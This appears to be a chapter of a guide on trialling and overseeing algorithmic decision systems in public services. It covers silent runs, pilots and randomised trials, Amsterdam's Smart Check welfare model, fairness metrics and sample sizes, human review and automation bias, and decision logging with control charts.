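Old files can show how often rival models disagree. They cannot show whether live data will arrive in the form the model expects, how staff will respond to a flag, or whether applicants will end up better off. To learn that, an office has to try the system on real cases. There are four main ways to do it, and an office can combine them:

| Trial | What happens | What it can reveal |
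|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The system scores live cases, but nobody who decides sees the scores | Broken data links, distribution shift, error rates |
| Limited pilot | Staff act on the results for a small number of real people | How staff use the flags, delays, complaints |
| Staged launch | The office extends the system step by step, with a check before each step | Problems that appear only in some places or at higher volume |
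| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which cases or staff get the system | Whether the system itself changed the outcomes |

### Silent runs

Hospitals have published reports on many silent runs. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for such runs in pathology, specifies that nobody may change the model during the run.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent run at a Toronto children's hospital in which a model failed completely. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. On archived images held back from training, it ranked a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one 90% of the time. On the 523 kidneys in the silent run, that figure fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

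The new patients were younger, so the researchers first added age and the side of the body to the model, which barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the archive contained JPEGs and the new images were PNGs. When the team resaved the new images as JPEGs, the figure rose to about 85%. They then retrained the model and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where it reached 91%. They needed this second run because they had chosen their fixes by looking at the first set of cases.

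Smaller drops in performance seem to be common. *DEPLOYR* (2023) reports a silent run of 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models generally ranked patients several percentage points less accurately than they had on past data, possibly because the archive included some information that wasn't yet available at the moment of prediction. *DEPLOYR* therefore recommends using the figures from the silent run, not the earlier test, to decide whether to go live.

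A silent run can measure errors only if someone finds out the right answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published runs. Far more of them reported technical scores than reported checking the model's output against what was true of the patients. In the housing-benefit office, investigators would have to examine the flagged files and a random sample of the others, without consequences for the applicants. Even then, the office wouldn't learn how investigators behave when they can see the score.

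### Pilots and staged launches

In a pilot, staff act on the results, so mistakes can hurt people. The office limits the damage by keeping the pilot small and short. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a successful silent run does not by itself justify moving to a pilot. It calls for acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge, and a way to go back before each new stage.

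*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a staged launch at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes and warn of possible mistakes. Penda's quality team first examined 100 random cases from an early version and found no harmful advice. But clinicians used that version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically and interrupt only for serious problems. In testing, the new version interrupted too often over missing details in a patient's history, so the team relaxed the threshold for interrupting.

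Penda then gave the tool to half of its clinicians, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Among their patients, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but chance could explain the difference. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the language model, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

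Because suppliers keep updating language models, one trial is not enough. Before switching to a new version, an office can test it on old files and run it silently alongside the current one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) raises the same concern about changes an organisation makes to its own instructions to the model.

### Randomised comparisons

Results can change during a pilot for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a rise in rents. If cases are randomly assigned to be handled with or without the system, such changes should affect both groups about equally.

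In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a risk score this way in a Colorado county's child protection service, where teams of social workers decide within minutes which reported families to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and rated the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams could see it only for randomly chosen households. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, so the teams did not see scores for the control group at any point in the trial.

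The trial covered 4,681 children. Those in households with a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families either way and did not simply follow the score. No test on old records could have shown this, because the benefit came from how people used the information. The evidence is not overwhelming, however, because a combined index of harm fell by only 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had also specified the index's six components in advance, but not the index itself.

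Random assignment can take little effort. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and researchers used the numbers to decide whether a judge would see a risk score before setting bail (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Such trials are still rare. *Man and machine* (2026) calls the Dane County trial the first field trial of its kind in the courts, and *Triage Score* (2026) reports another in Utah.

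A judge who sees scores in some cases may start to treat the other cases differently too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how changes in judges' behaviour can distort the measured effect. An office can reduce this problem by assigning the system by staff member instead of by applicant, as Penda did. This requires many staff, because a few unusually strict investigators in one group could hide the system's effect.

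### How Amsterdam built and tested Smart Check

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that public agencies use. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a valuable exception because the city gave journalists its code, documents and totals from its data.

When Amsterdam residents applied for welfare, caseworkers decided which applications to pass to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced. The city wanted a model to do this screening instead, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

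The model used 15 pieces of information, or features, about each applicant, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that could stand in for them. They chose a type of model that let staff trace each score back to individual features. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

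The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The earlier example of a 50% and a 7% error rate shows how such a mismatch makes most flags wrong. The city also admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers in the same way, and found that they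 wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western files and 45 of 100 Western files were labelled "investigation worthy". If the training program counts each labelled non-Western file as 0.875 of a file and each labelled Western file as 1.17, both groups have about 52.5 labelled files. It adjusts the weights of the remaining files in the opposite direction so that each group still adds up to 100. Nationality is then no longer correlated with the label in the weighted data.

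After Amsterdam reweighted its data, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, unfairly.

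### Conflicts between fairness measures

Amsterdam judged fairness by the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. Other measures give a different picture of the original model, as Lighthouse Reports' figures show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone in the group (statistical parity compares these) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
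| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

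The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group whose applications really need investigating, TPR the share of those that the model finds, FPR the false positive rate and FDR the false discovery rate. Then:

FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR)

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Even if TPR and FDR had been equal, the false positive rate would have been about 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. As long as p differs between the groups, no model can equalise all three measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never finds a true case.

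A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it suggests that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But the designers do have to choose which gap matters most. The makers of COMPAS, the reoffending score, prefer to compare how often a high-risk label is right for each group. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) finds that it is right more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although Black defendants also have the higher false positive rate.

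### The pilot

Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, although the Algorithm Register gives April to July. The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed an investigation, a second carried out the investigation, and a third, from another department, made the final decision.

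The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

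This disagreement is hard to settle because the pilot had no proper comparison group. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody knows which of the same applicants the caseworkers would have flagged. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed each application at the same time. But the register describes an employee checking files that the model had already flagged, which would not show what a caseworker would have done without the flag.

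In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council backed the decision the following April.

### How many people a trial needs

Small groups can differ a lot by chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people a fairness test needs. For two groups of equal size with false positive shares a and b, the number in each group is:

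n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will find a gap 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real gap, at 80%. Telling a share of 14% from one of 18%, roughly the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the table, requires 7.85 × 0.268 / 0.0016, or about 1,315 people in each group.

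Detecting a smaller gap takes far more people. Telling 14% from 16%, for example, takes about 5,000 in each group. Unequal group sizes also raise the total. If the group with the 18% share makes up only a fifth of applicants, the trial needs a total of about 4,360 people, instead of 2,630 with equal groups.

Amsterdam's pilot was too small for this. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a test would have had only about a 59% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 14% and 18%. The 22% difference between women and men could also be partly luck. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of men and 17% of women, with 800 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time. Lighthouse Reports also examined eight ways of dividing the applicants, and eight independent tests would raise at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

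### What might explain the reversal

The threshold probably explains why investigations increased. The model had learned from data in which more than half of cases needed investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was likely to flag too many ordinary applicants. If the city kept the scores, it could check this without any new applicants by counting how many correct and incorrect flags would remain at 0.65 or 0.75. But Lighthouse Reports points out that a low threshold does not readily explain why the bias changed direction.

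Conflicting fairness measures can't explain the change either, because it appeared in the false positive share, the same measure the city had used before. The reweighting alone can't explain it, because the reweighted model had looked fair on earlier data.

That leaves distribution shift, a change in how investigators judged the files, and chance. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021–22. If investigators had become more willing to clear Dutch women, more flags on those women would have counted as wrong, and the model would have appeared more biased against them. The published totals cannot separate these causes. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help only partly, because investigators had not checked most of the people whom only that model would have flagged.

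The city could have learned more by asking two investigators to judge a sample of old and new files without knowing the date or the score. If they cleared the same kinds of people in both years, a change in judgment would be a less likely cause. The city also needed more cases to rule out chance.

### Whether the trial failed

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the system failed despite all the city's efforts. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022 the Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, had told the city to stop. The council argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but went ahead. This put real applicants at risk, because even an investigation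 that finds nothing can delay money they need.

But Amsterdam's trial served its purpose by stopping a bad system. The first test revealed the bias against migrants before it could affect anyone, and the pilot exposed further problems after about 1,600 applications. Australian officials, by contrast, launched Robodebt even though they knew from their pilots that most people did not respond to its letters. Amsterdam's work also uncovered bias among its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that ending the pilot was also a decision to return to the caseworkers' process.

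The trial gave the alderman good reason not to expand Smart Check, but it could not show whether the model treated people worse than his caseworkers did. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. No trial of any size could provide that certainty, and the caseworkers would not have met that standard either.

### What to settle before a trial starts

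Once results arrive, people can choose whichever measure supports the decision they already favour. The housing-benefit office should therefore write down five things before its first case:

- **Measures.** The office might choose the false positive share and the share of flags that investigators confirm, and decide that a gap of four percentage points between groups is the most it will accept. Singh and colleagues suggest that the gap under the existing process could serve as the limit. They also note that an organisation testing its own system may want to reverse the usual burden of proof, so that it has to show the gap is below the limit. Otherwise a trial that is too small will find no significant gap and look reassuring.
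- **Groups.** The office should name the groups it will compare, including combinations such as migrant women, and check that each will be large enough. If one won't be, it should say so in advance.
- **Comparison.** A lottery could send half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers. To detect a gap between 14% and 18% among men and women in each half, the office would need about 5,260 applicants. At Amsterdam's pace of 1,600 in three to five months, that would take ten to sixteen months. Paul de Koning, who managed the Amsterdam pilot, had wanted about twelve more.
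- **Stopping rule.** Serious harm should stop the trial at once, for example if the office wrongly withholds a household's rent money for more than seven days. For the fairness figures, the office should fix the number of times it will look. Five looks at the growing data, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.
- **Who decides.** One named person should have the power to return all cases to the old process on the same day. That person should not be the manager who promised the savings.

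## Human review of individual decisions

A system that does well in a trial will still make mistakes, so many organisations use human review, in which a person examines an individual automated result and has the power to change it. In the housing-benefit office, an investigator might read each flagged file before anyone suspends a payment. The investigator should catch the model's errors and consider facts that the application form left out. Review also gives the applicant a named official who has to answer for the decision.

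### What the GDPR and the AI Act require

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

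An agency could get around the word "solely" by having someone click "approve" on every result. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes European guidance that rules this out by requiring human involvement to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

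Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26(2) requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty applies before December 2027.

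Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act mentions automation bias only in the supplier's duties. The supplier controls the screen design and the instructions, but heavy workloads also cause the bias, and only the organisation using the system can reduce those workloads. They therefore read Article 26, which sets out that organisation's duties, as covering automation bias too. They worry that suppliers will simply add a warning to the manual. A supplier could also overcorrect and design screens that lead reviewers to reject many correct results.

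Enforcement will be difficult, because a single wrong decision rarely proves that the reviewer relied too heavily on the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the system's records. If an investigator confirmed 40 flags in ten minutes, for example, the log would be strong evidence of over-reliance, even without the case files.

### What a reviewer needs

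A reviewer needs at least four things:

- enough time to read the file (an investigator with 150 flagged files and 75 hours a month has half an hour for each, including any phone calls)
- information that the model did not have, such as the payslips themselves or the applicant's explanation
- authority to reverse the result without suffering for it
- feedback on past decisions, including the outcomes of appeals, because investigators who never hear about their mistakes can't learn from them

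From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers could override the category but had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

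Formal authority may also achieve little if the reviewer's employer has other priorities. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals oversaw AI recommendations on hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one without that aim, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

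### The college admissions experiment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment that tested whether reviewers pass arbitrary differences between models on to the people they assess. The experiment took place at a selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Researchers trained two models of the same type to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate. On earlier applications, they ranked a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 87% and 88% of the time.

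Each of the two models gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, showing which tenth (decile) of the ranking the applicant fell into. For each of the 19,545 applications, the researchers chose one of the two scores at random. Admissions officers saw only that score and did not know which model had produced it. Because of predictive multiplicity, the two scores differed for 73.2% of applicants.

The researchers wanted to know how much an applicant gains if officers see the higher score. Let H be the higher score, L the lower one, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. The quantity they estimated is:

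E[Y(H) − Y(L)], averaged over the applicants whose two scores differ

Officers never saw both scores for the same applicant. But because the choice was random, the researchers could compare admission rates between those shown with the higher score and those shown with the lower one:

| | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Admitted when officers saw the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score (7,166 applicants) | 4.2% | 4.5% |
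| Model 2 gave the higher score (7,139 applicants) | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| All 14,305 | 4.0% | 4.4% |

Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). The 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 1.1 points, so the true effect could well be zero. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. There was also no clear effect among the 3,561 applicants with differing scores who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, although they were much more likely to be admitted.

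The experiment can't rule out an effect of one percentage point. That would be small in absolute terms, but it would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4% to 5%, an increase of a quarter. The experiment does rule out the worst case, in which officers simply admit the applicants with high scores.

Applicants with higher displayed scores were more likely to be admitted, but this doesn't show that the scores influenced the officers. The models had learned to predict the officers' decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at a score. It is unclear from the results whether officers gave the scores little weight or used them but ignored small differences.

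The university's officers were experienced, and they could read recommendation letters and school reports that the models did not have. The score was a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and no score led automatically to rejection. A benefit clerk might behave very differently with five minutes per file and software that suspends payment unless the clerk objects. The experiment also did not test whether the officers' decisions were good, or whether they would have decided differently without a score.

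### How automation bias affects reviewers

Automation bias can lead an investigator to overlook a forged payslip because the model did not flag the file, or to suspend a correct claim because the model flagged it. Experts make such mistakes too. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists of all experience levels were significantly less accurate.

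How often staff agree with a system is weak evidence of this bias. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, the prison risk system, only 3.2% of the time. But if a system is right in 95% of cases, a perfect reviewer and a careless one who overrides it in the wrong 5% of cases will both agree with it 95% of the time.

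Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 relied on staff discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all these policies depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. In the studies Green reviews, people often followed bad advice and rejected good advice. For example, police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system believed the matches three times as often as they should have.

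Green also objects that human review makes bad systems acceptable. A supplier can promote its software as better than human judgment, then respond to criticism of its errors by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the employee who reviewed the decision takes the blame for a system that managers chose. Green cites a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider COMPAS reoffending scores when sentencing. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the score, but there is no reason to use scores if they may never change a sentence.

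Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments, many of them with laypeople. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), a later experiment of this kind, measured which errors people correct. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American high school students ranked in a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They saw nine facts about each student and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to accept the recommendation, while the other could change it.

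Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, but on average they made it slightly worse. Their predictions were off by 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 in the group that had to accept it (p = 0.04). They were also less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors, those off by at least 26 points (60%, compared with 64% of the others), and they made smaller adjustments when they did.

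A likely reason is that participants could not recognise the large errors. They had only the information the model used, and nobody told them how accurate their earlier predictions had been. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, a person relying on the same nine facts would be as likely as the model to predict too low a score. An investigator in the benefit office who sees only the score and the application form would have the same problem.

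### Kentucky's bail judges

Reviewers can also add differences of their own. Judges in Kentucky decide whether defendants must pay money to leave jail before trial. The state already used an algorithm to predict the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. In 2011 it added an explicit recommendation of lenient bail for lower-risk defendants, without changing the predictions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used this change as a natural experiment, comparing cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. The recommendations increased lenient bail by 30–40% in borderline cases.

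If judges used the algorithm only to learn about risk, the recommendations should have made no difference, because they contained no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that they changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it in defense, while one who ignored it must take the blame. This may help to explain the contrast with the admissions officers, whose scores came without a recommendation they could cite.

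The recommendations did not help all defendants equally. In slides from an earlier stage of the research, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black than for white defendants with the same risk score. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed such tools, and that reforms based on them had little or no effect on incarceration. A defendant's result may therefore depend on which judge hears the case, even if all judges use the same model.

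Whether reviewers follow a recommendation may depend on when they make the decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The number of defendants who broke the rules before trial changed little.

Reviewers may sometimes be justified in departing from a risk score. In Virginia, judges gave young defendants shorter sentences than their high risk scores would suggest. This may be reasonable if the judges thought young people were less to blame, even though it weakens the link between risk and sentence. Comparing the sentences with the risk scores cannot show whether the judges were right, because the scores predict only reoffending and a sentence has other purposes.

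### Allegheny County's child welfare workers

The strongest evidence that reviewers can correct a model comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Since 2016, workers on its child welfare hotline have used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied how the workers responded. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, workers were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They couldn't see the correct score, so something else about the case must have made them doubt the one they were shown.

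Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have decided. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 20% under the algorithm and 9% under the workers. The smaller gap shows that the workers were not just confirming the scores, but it doesn't prove that they were right about more children.

Unlike Sele and Chugunova's students, the hotline workers could consider what the caller had said, which the score did not use. In a trial at Georgia State University, an estimated two-thirds of academic advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts that the algorithm lacked. These studies do not prove that extra information caused the better results, since the workers also had more experience and more at stake. Still, an agency that wants its reviewers to catch errors should at least let them check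 the score against information it does not use.

### Comparing remedies

Reviewers can reduce automation bias by recording their own judgment before they see the system's. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements in three fictional criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, and half judged it afterwards. All participants also had to confirm or change the AI's answer.

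| Participants who were correct | Judged first | Saw the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's answer, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgment in both cases, AI right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer did much better when the AI was wrong, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the answer. The remaining difference, 43.2% against 34.2%, could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants confirmed the AI's wrong answer, while 67 settled on "medium", so the error seems mainly to have made people unsure. When the AI was right, participants who had not yet seen its answer did much worse than those who had.

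These results suggest that the benefit office should not let investigators revise their first judgments after seeing the score. It could instead send every disagreement with the model to a second investigator, who would not see the score either. If the first investigator and the model disagreed about 30 of the 150 flagged files, this would add 30 reviews a month. The experiment did not include this arrangement, so the office would have to test it.

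Another remedy is to require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. Green notes that Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. If agreement takes one click and disagreement takes a page of writing, an investigator in a hurry has a good reason to agree. Requiring a reason in both cases would remove this incentive. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people made fewer automation errors if they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions, which gives this remedy some indirect support. But staff can easily paste the same sentence into every file, so the form should ask for something specific, such as the document that shows the error.

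A manager can also audit a sample of the files in which the investigator agreed with the system. A second investigator examines them without seeing the score or the first decision. If one agreement in 20 is wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such error, but gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds mistakes after they have taken effect and does not help people whose files are not sampled.

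Planted test cases avoid the problem of not knowing the right answer. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans and immediately show screeners whether they spotted them. The benefit office could similarly take 40 old files that it knows to be correct and add a false flag to 20 of them at random. If investigators clear 18 of the 20 unflagged files but only 11 of the 20 flagged ones, the flag is probably causing errors. The office would have to make sure that no letters go out to the households in the test. This method measures automation bias in an office's own staff more directly than the other remedies here, but staff may become more careful only when they suspect a test.

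Training and explanations seem less dependable. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. The EDPS is more hopeful about training that exposes staff to actual failures of the system. It also describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong advice on antidepressants led to worse choices when it came with a simple explanation. Other research found that explanations reduced overreliance on the system during difficult tasks. Because the findings are mixed, an office should test a particular explanation on its own staff before relying on it.

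### Constraints set in advance

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, argues that correcting individual results is too slow and inconsistent, and that governments should instead build limits into a system before they switch it on. If police software sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, for example, Santoro would have the people responsible fix its data and goals rather than ask dispatchers to second-guess it. Santoro would also add to the model any cues human experts rely on that are systematic enough to describe.

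Santoro offers no data, but arithmetic supports part of the argument. In the earlier example, the benefit office wrongly flags 90 households and leaves them without payment for eight weeks. If reviewers immediately clear 60% of them, 36 households still go without the benefit for a combined 288 weeks. Without any review, the seven-day rule from the hazard analysis would limit the total to 90 weeks, because it also protects the households whose files mislead the reviewer. With both measures, the total would be 36 weeks. Under the rule, however, the office would also resume paying some households whose applications do contain errors.

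The main reply is that nobody can write a rule for a situation they have not thought of. Green argues that some decisions need human discretion because they involve conflicting aims and cases that are hard to classify beforehand. On this view, a reliable algorithm may decide routine questions largely alone, while an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that call for judgment. In the remaining cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

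Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can actually oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green therefore does not treat discretion as an excuse for poor design, and agrees with Santoro that the most important decisions come before launch. They disagree about whether good design can capture most of what an experienced official would notice.

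The case of the cleaner who is paid every four weeks shows why an office needs both. Her claim closes because two paydays fall in one month, and the seven-day limit does not help because the software has ended the claim rather than suspending it. An investigator who reads her payslips can see the problem in a minute and reopen the claim. But the software will close it again the next time she has two paydays in a month, and will do the same to everyone else on her pay cycle, unless the investigator can report the fault to someone with the power to change the rule or stop the system.

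## Monitoring a system in use and stopping it

An investigator who reopens the cleaner's claim helps one person. To help everyone else on her pay cycle, the office has to know which claims the software closed, what income figures it used and who can change the rule. This takes a routine that lasts as long as the system does:

1. Log each decision, with its inputs and the version of the model.
2. Watch the inputs, outputs, outcomes and complaints.
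3. Set limits in advance at which somebody must investigate.
4. Find the cause of each alarm.
5. Correct the fault, go back to an earlier version, or stop the system.

### What to log

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, work out what an organisation should record so that others can examine its decisions later. They borrow from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether officials reached a decision properly, not whether it was the right one. A court can do this without understanding how a model calculates its scores, as long as it can see which facts went in, what came out and what staff did next. In the housing-benefit office, four kinds of record would cover most of this:

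| Record | What the office can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The inputs, exactly as the model received them | Whether another version would have decided differently |
| The model version, threshold, score and time | Whom a faulty version affected |
| What the investigator saw and did, and for how long | Whether anyone really reviewed the flag |
| Letters, suspended payments and appeals | What happened to the household |

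Cobbe and colleagues want the log to record what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from the manual. If the manual requires investigators to phone a household before suspending its benefit, the log should show whether they called.

Logging everything would also be a mistake. It takes a lot of storage, exposes private details if the records leak, and can make the important facts hard to find. Cobbe and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide first who may need to examine the system, such as a manager, a regulator or a court, and then record what those people would need.

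Good records matter more once software replaces front-line staff. Caetano and colleagues point out that machines do exactly as instructed and never complain, and that auditors used to asking people for their reasons may learn nothing from a system that doesn't record the reasons for its decisions. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a benefit office, since Robodebt raised debts over payments made up to five years earlier. The office should keep its logs for at least as long as people can challenge its decisions.

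### A control chart for the flag rate

A broken data link or a change in the applicants (distribution shift) is often first visible in the share of cases the model flags. That share also varies by chance. A control chart, which factories have used since the 1920s, helps staff distinguish chance variation from the effects of such changes.

Suppose a larger benefit office handles 1,000 applications a week, and its model normally flags 7% of them. With p for the normal rate and n for the number of cases, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate varies by chance, is:

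√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.07 × 0.93/1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points

The usual alarm limits are three standard deviations above and below the normal rate. The office can also draw a chart for a smaller group of applicants, such as people with disabilities, but the limits are then much wider:

| Chart | Cases | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office, one week | 1,000 | 4.6% | 9.4% |
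| Smaller group, one week | 100 | none | 14.7% |
| Smaller group, four weeks together | 400 | 3.2% | 10.8% |

If the smaller group's flag rate doubles to 14%, it is still below the weekly limit of 14.7%. Random variation gives the weekly chart about a 43% chance of raising an alarm in any one week, so the doubling will probably go unnoticed at first. The chart for the whole office doesn't help, because seven extra flags raise the overall rate only from 7% to 7.7%. Combining four weeks of data raises the chance of an alarm to about 96%, but the office has to wait a month.

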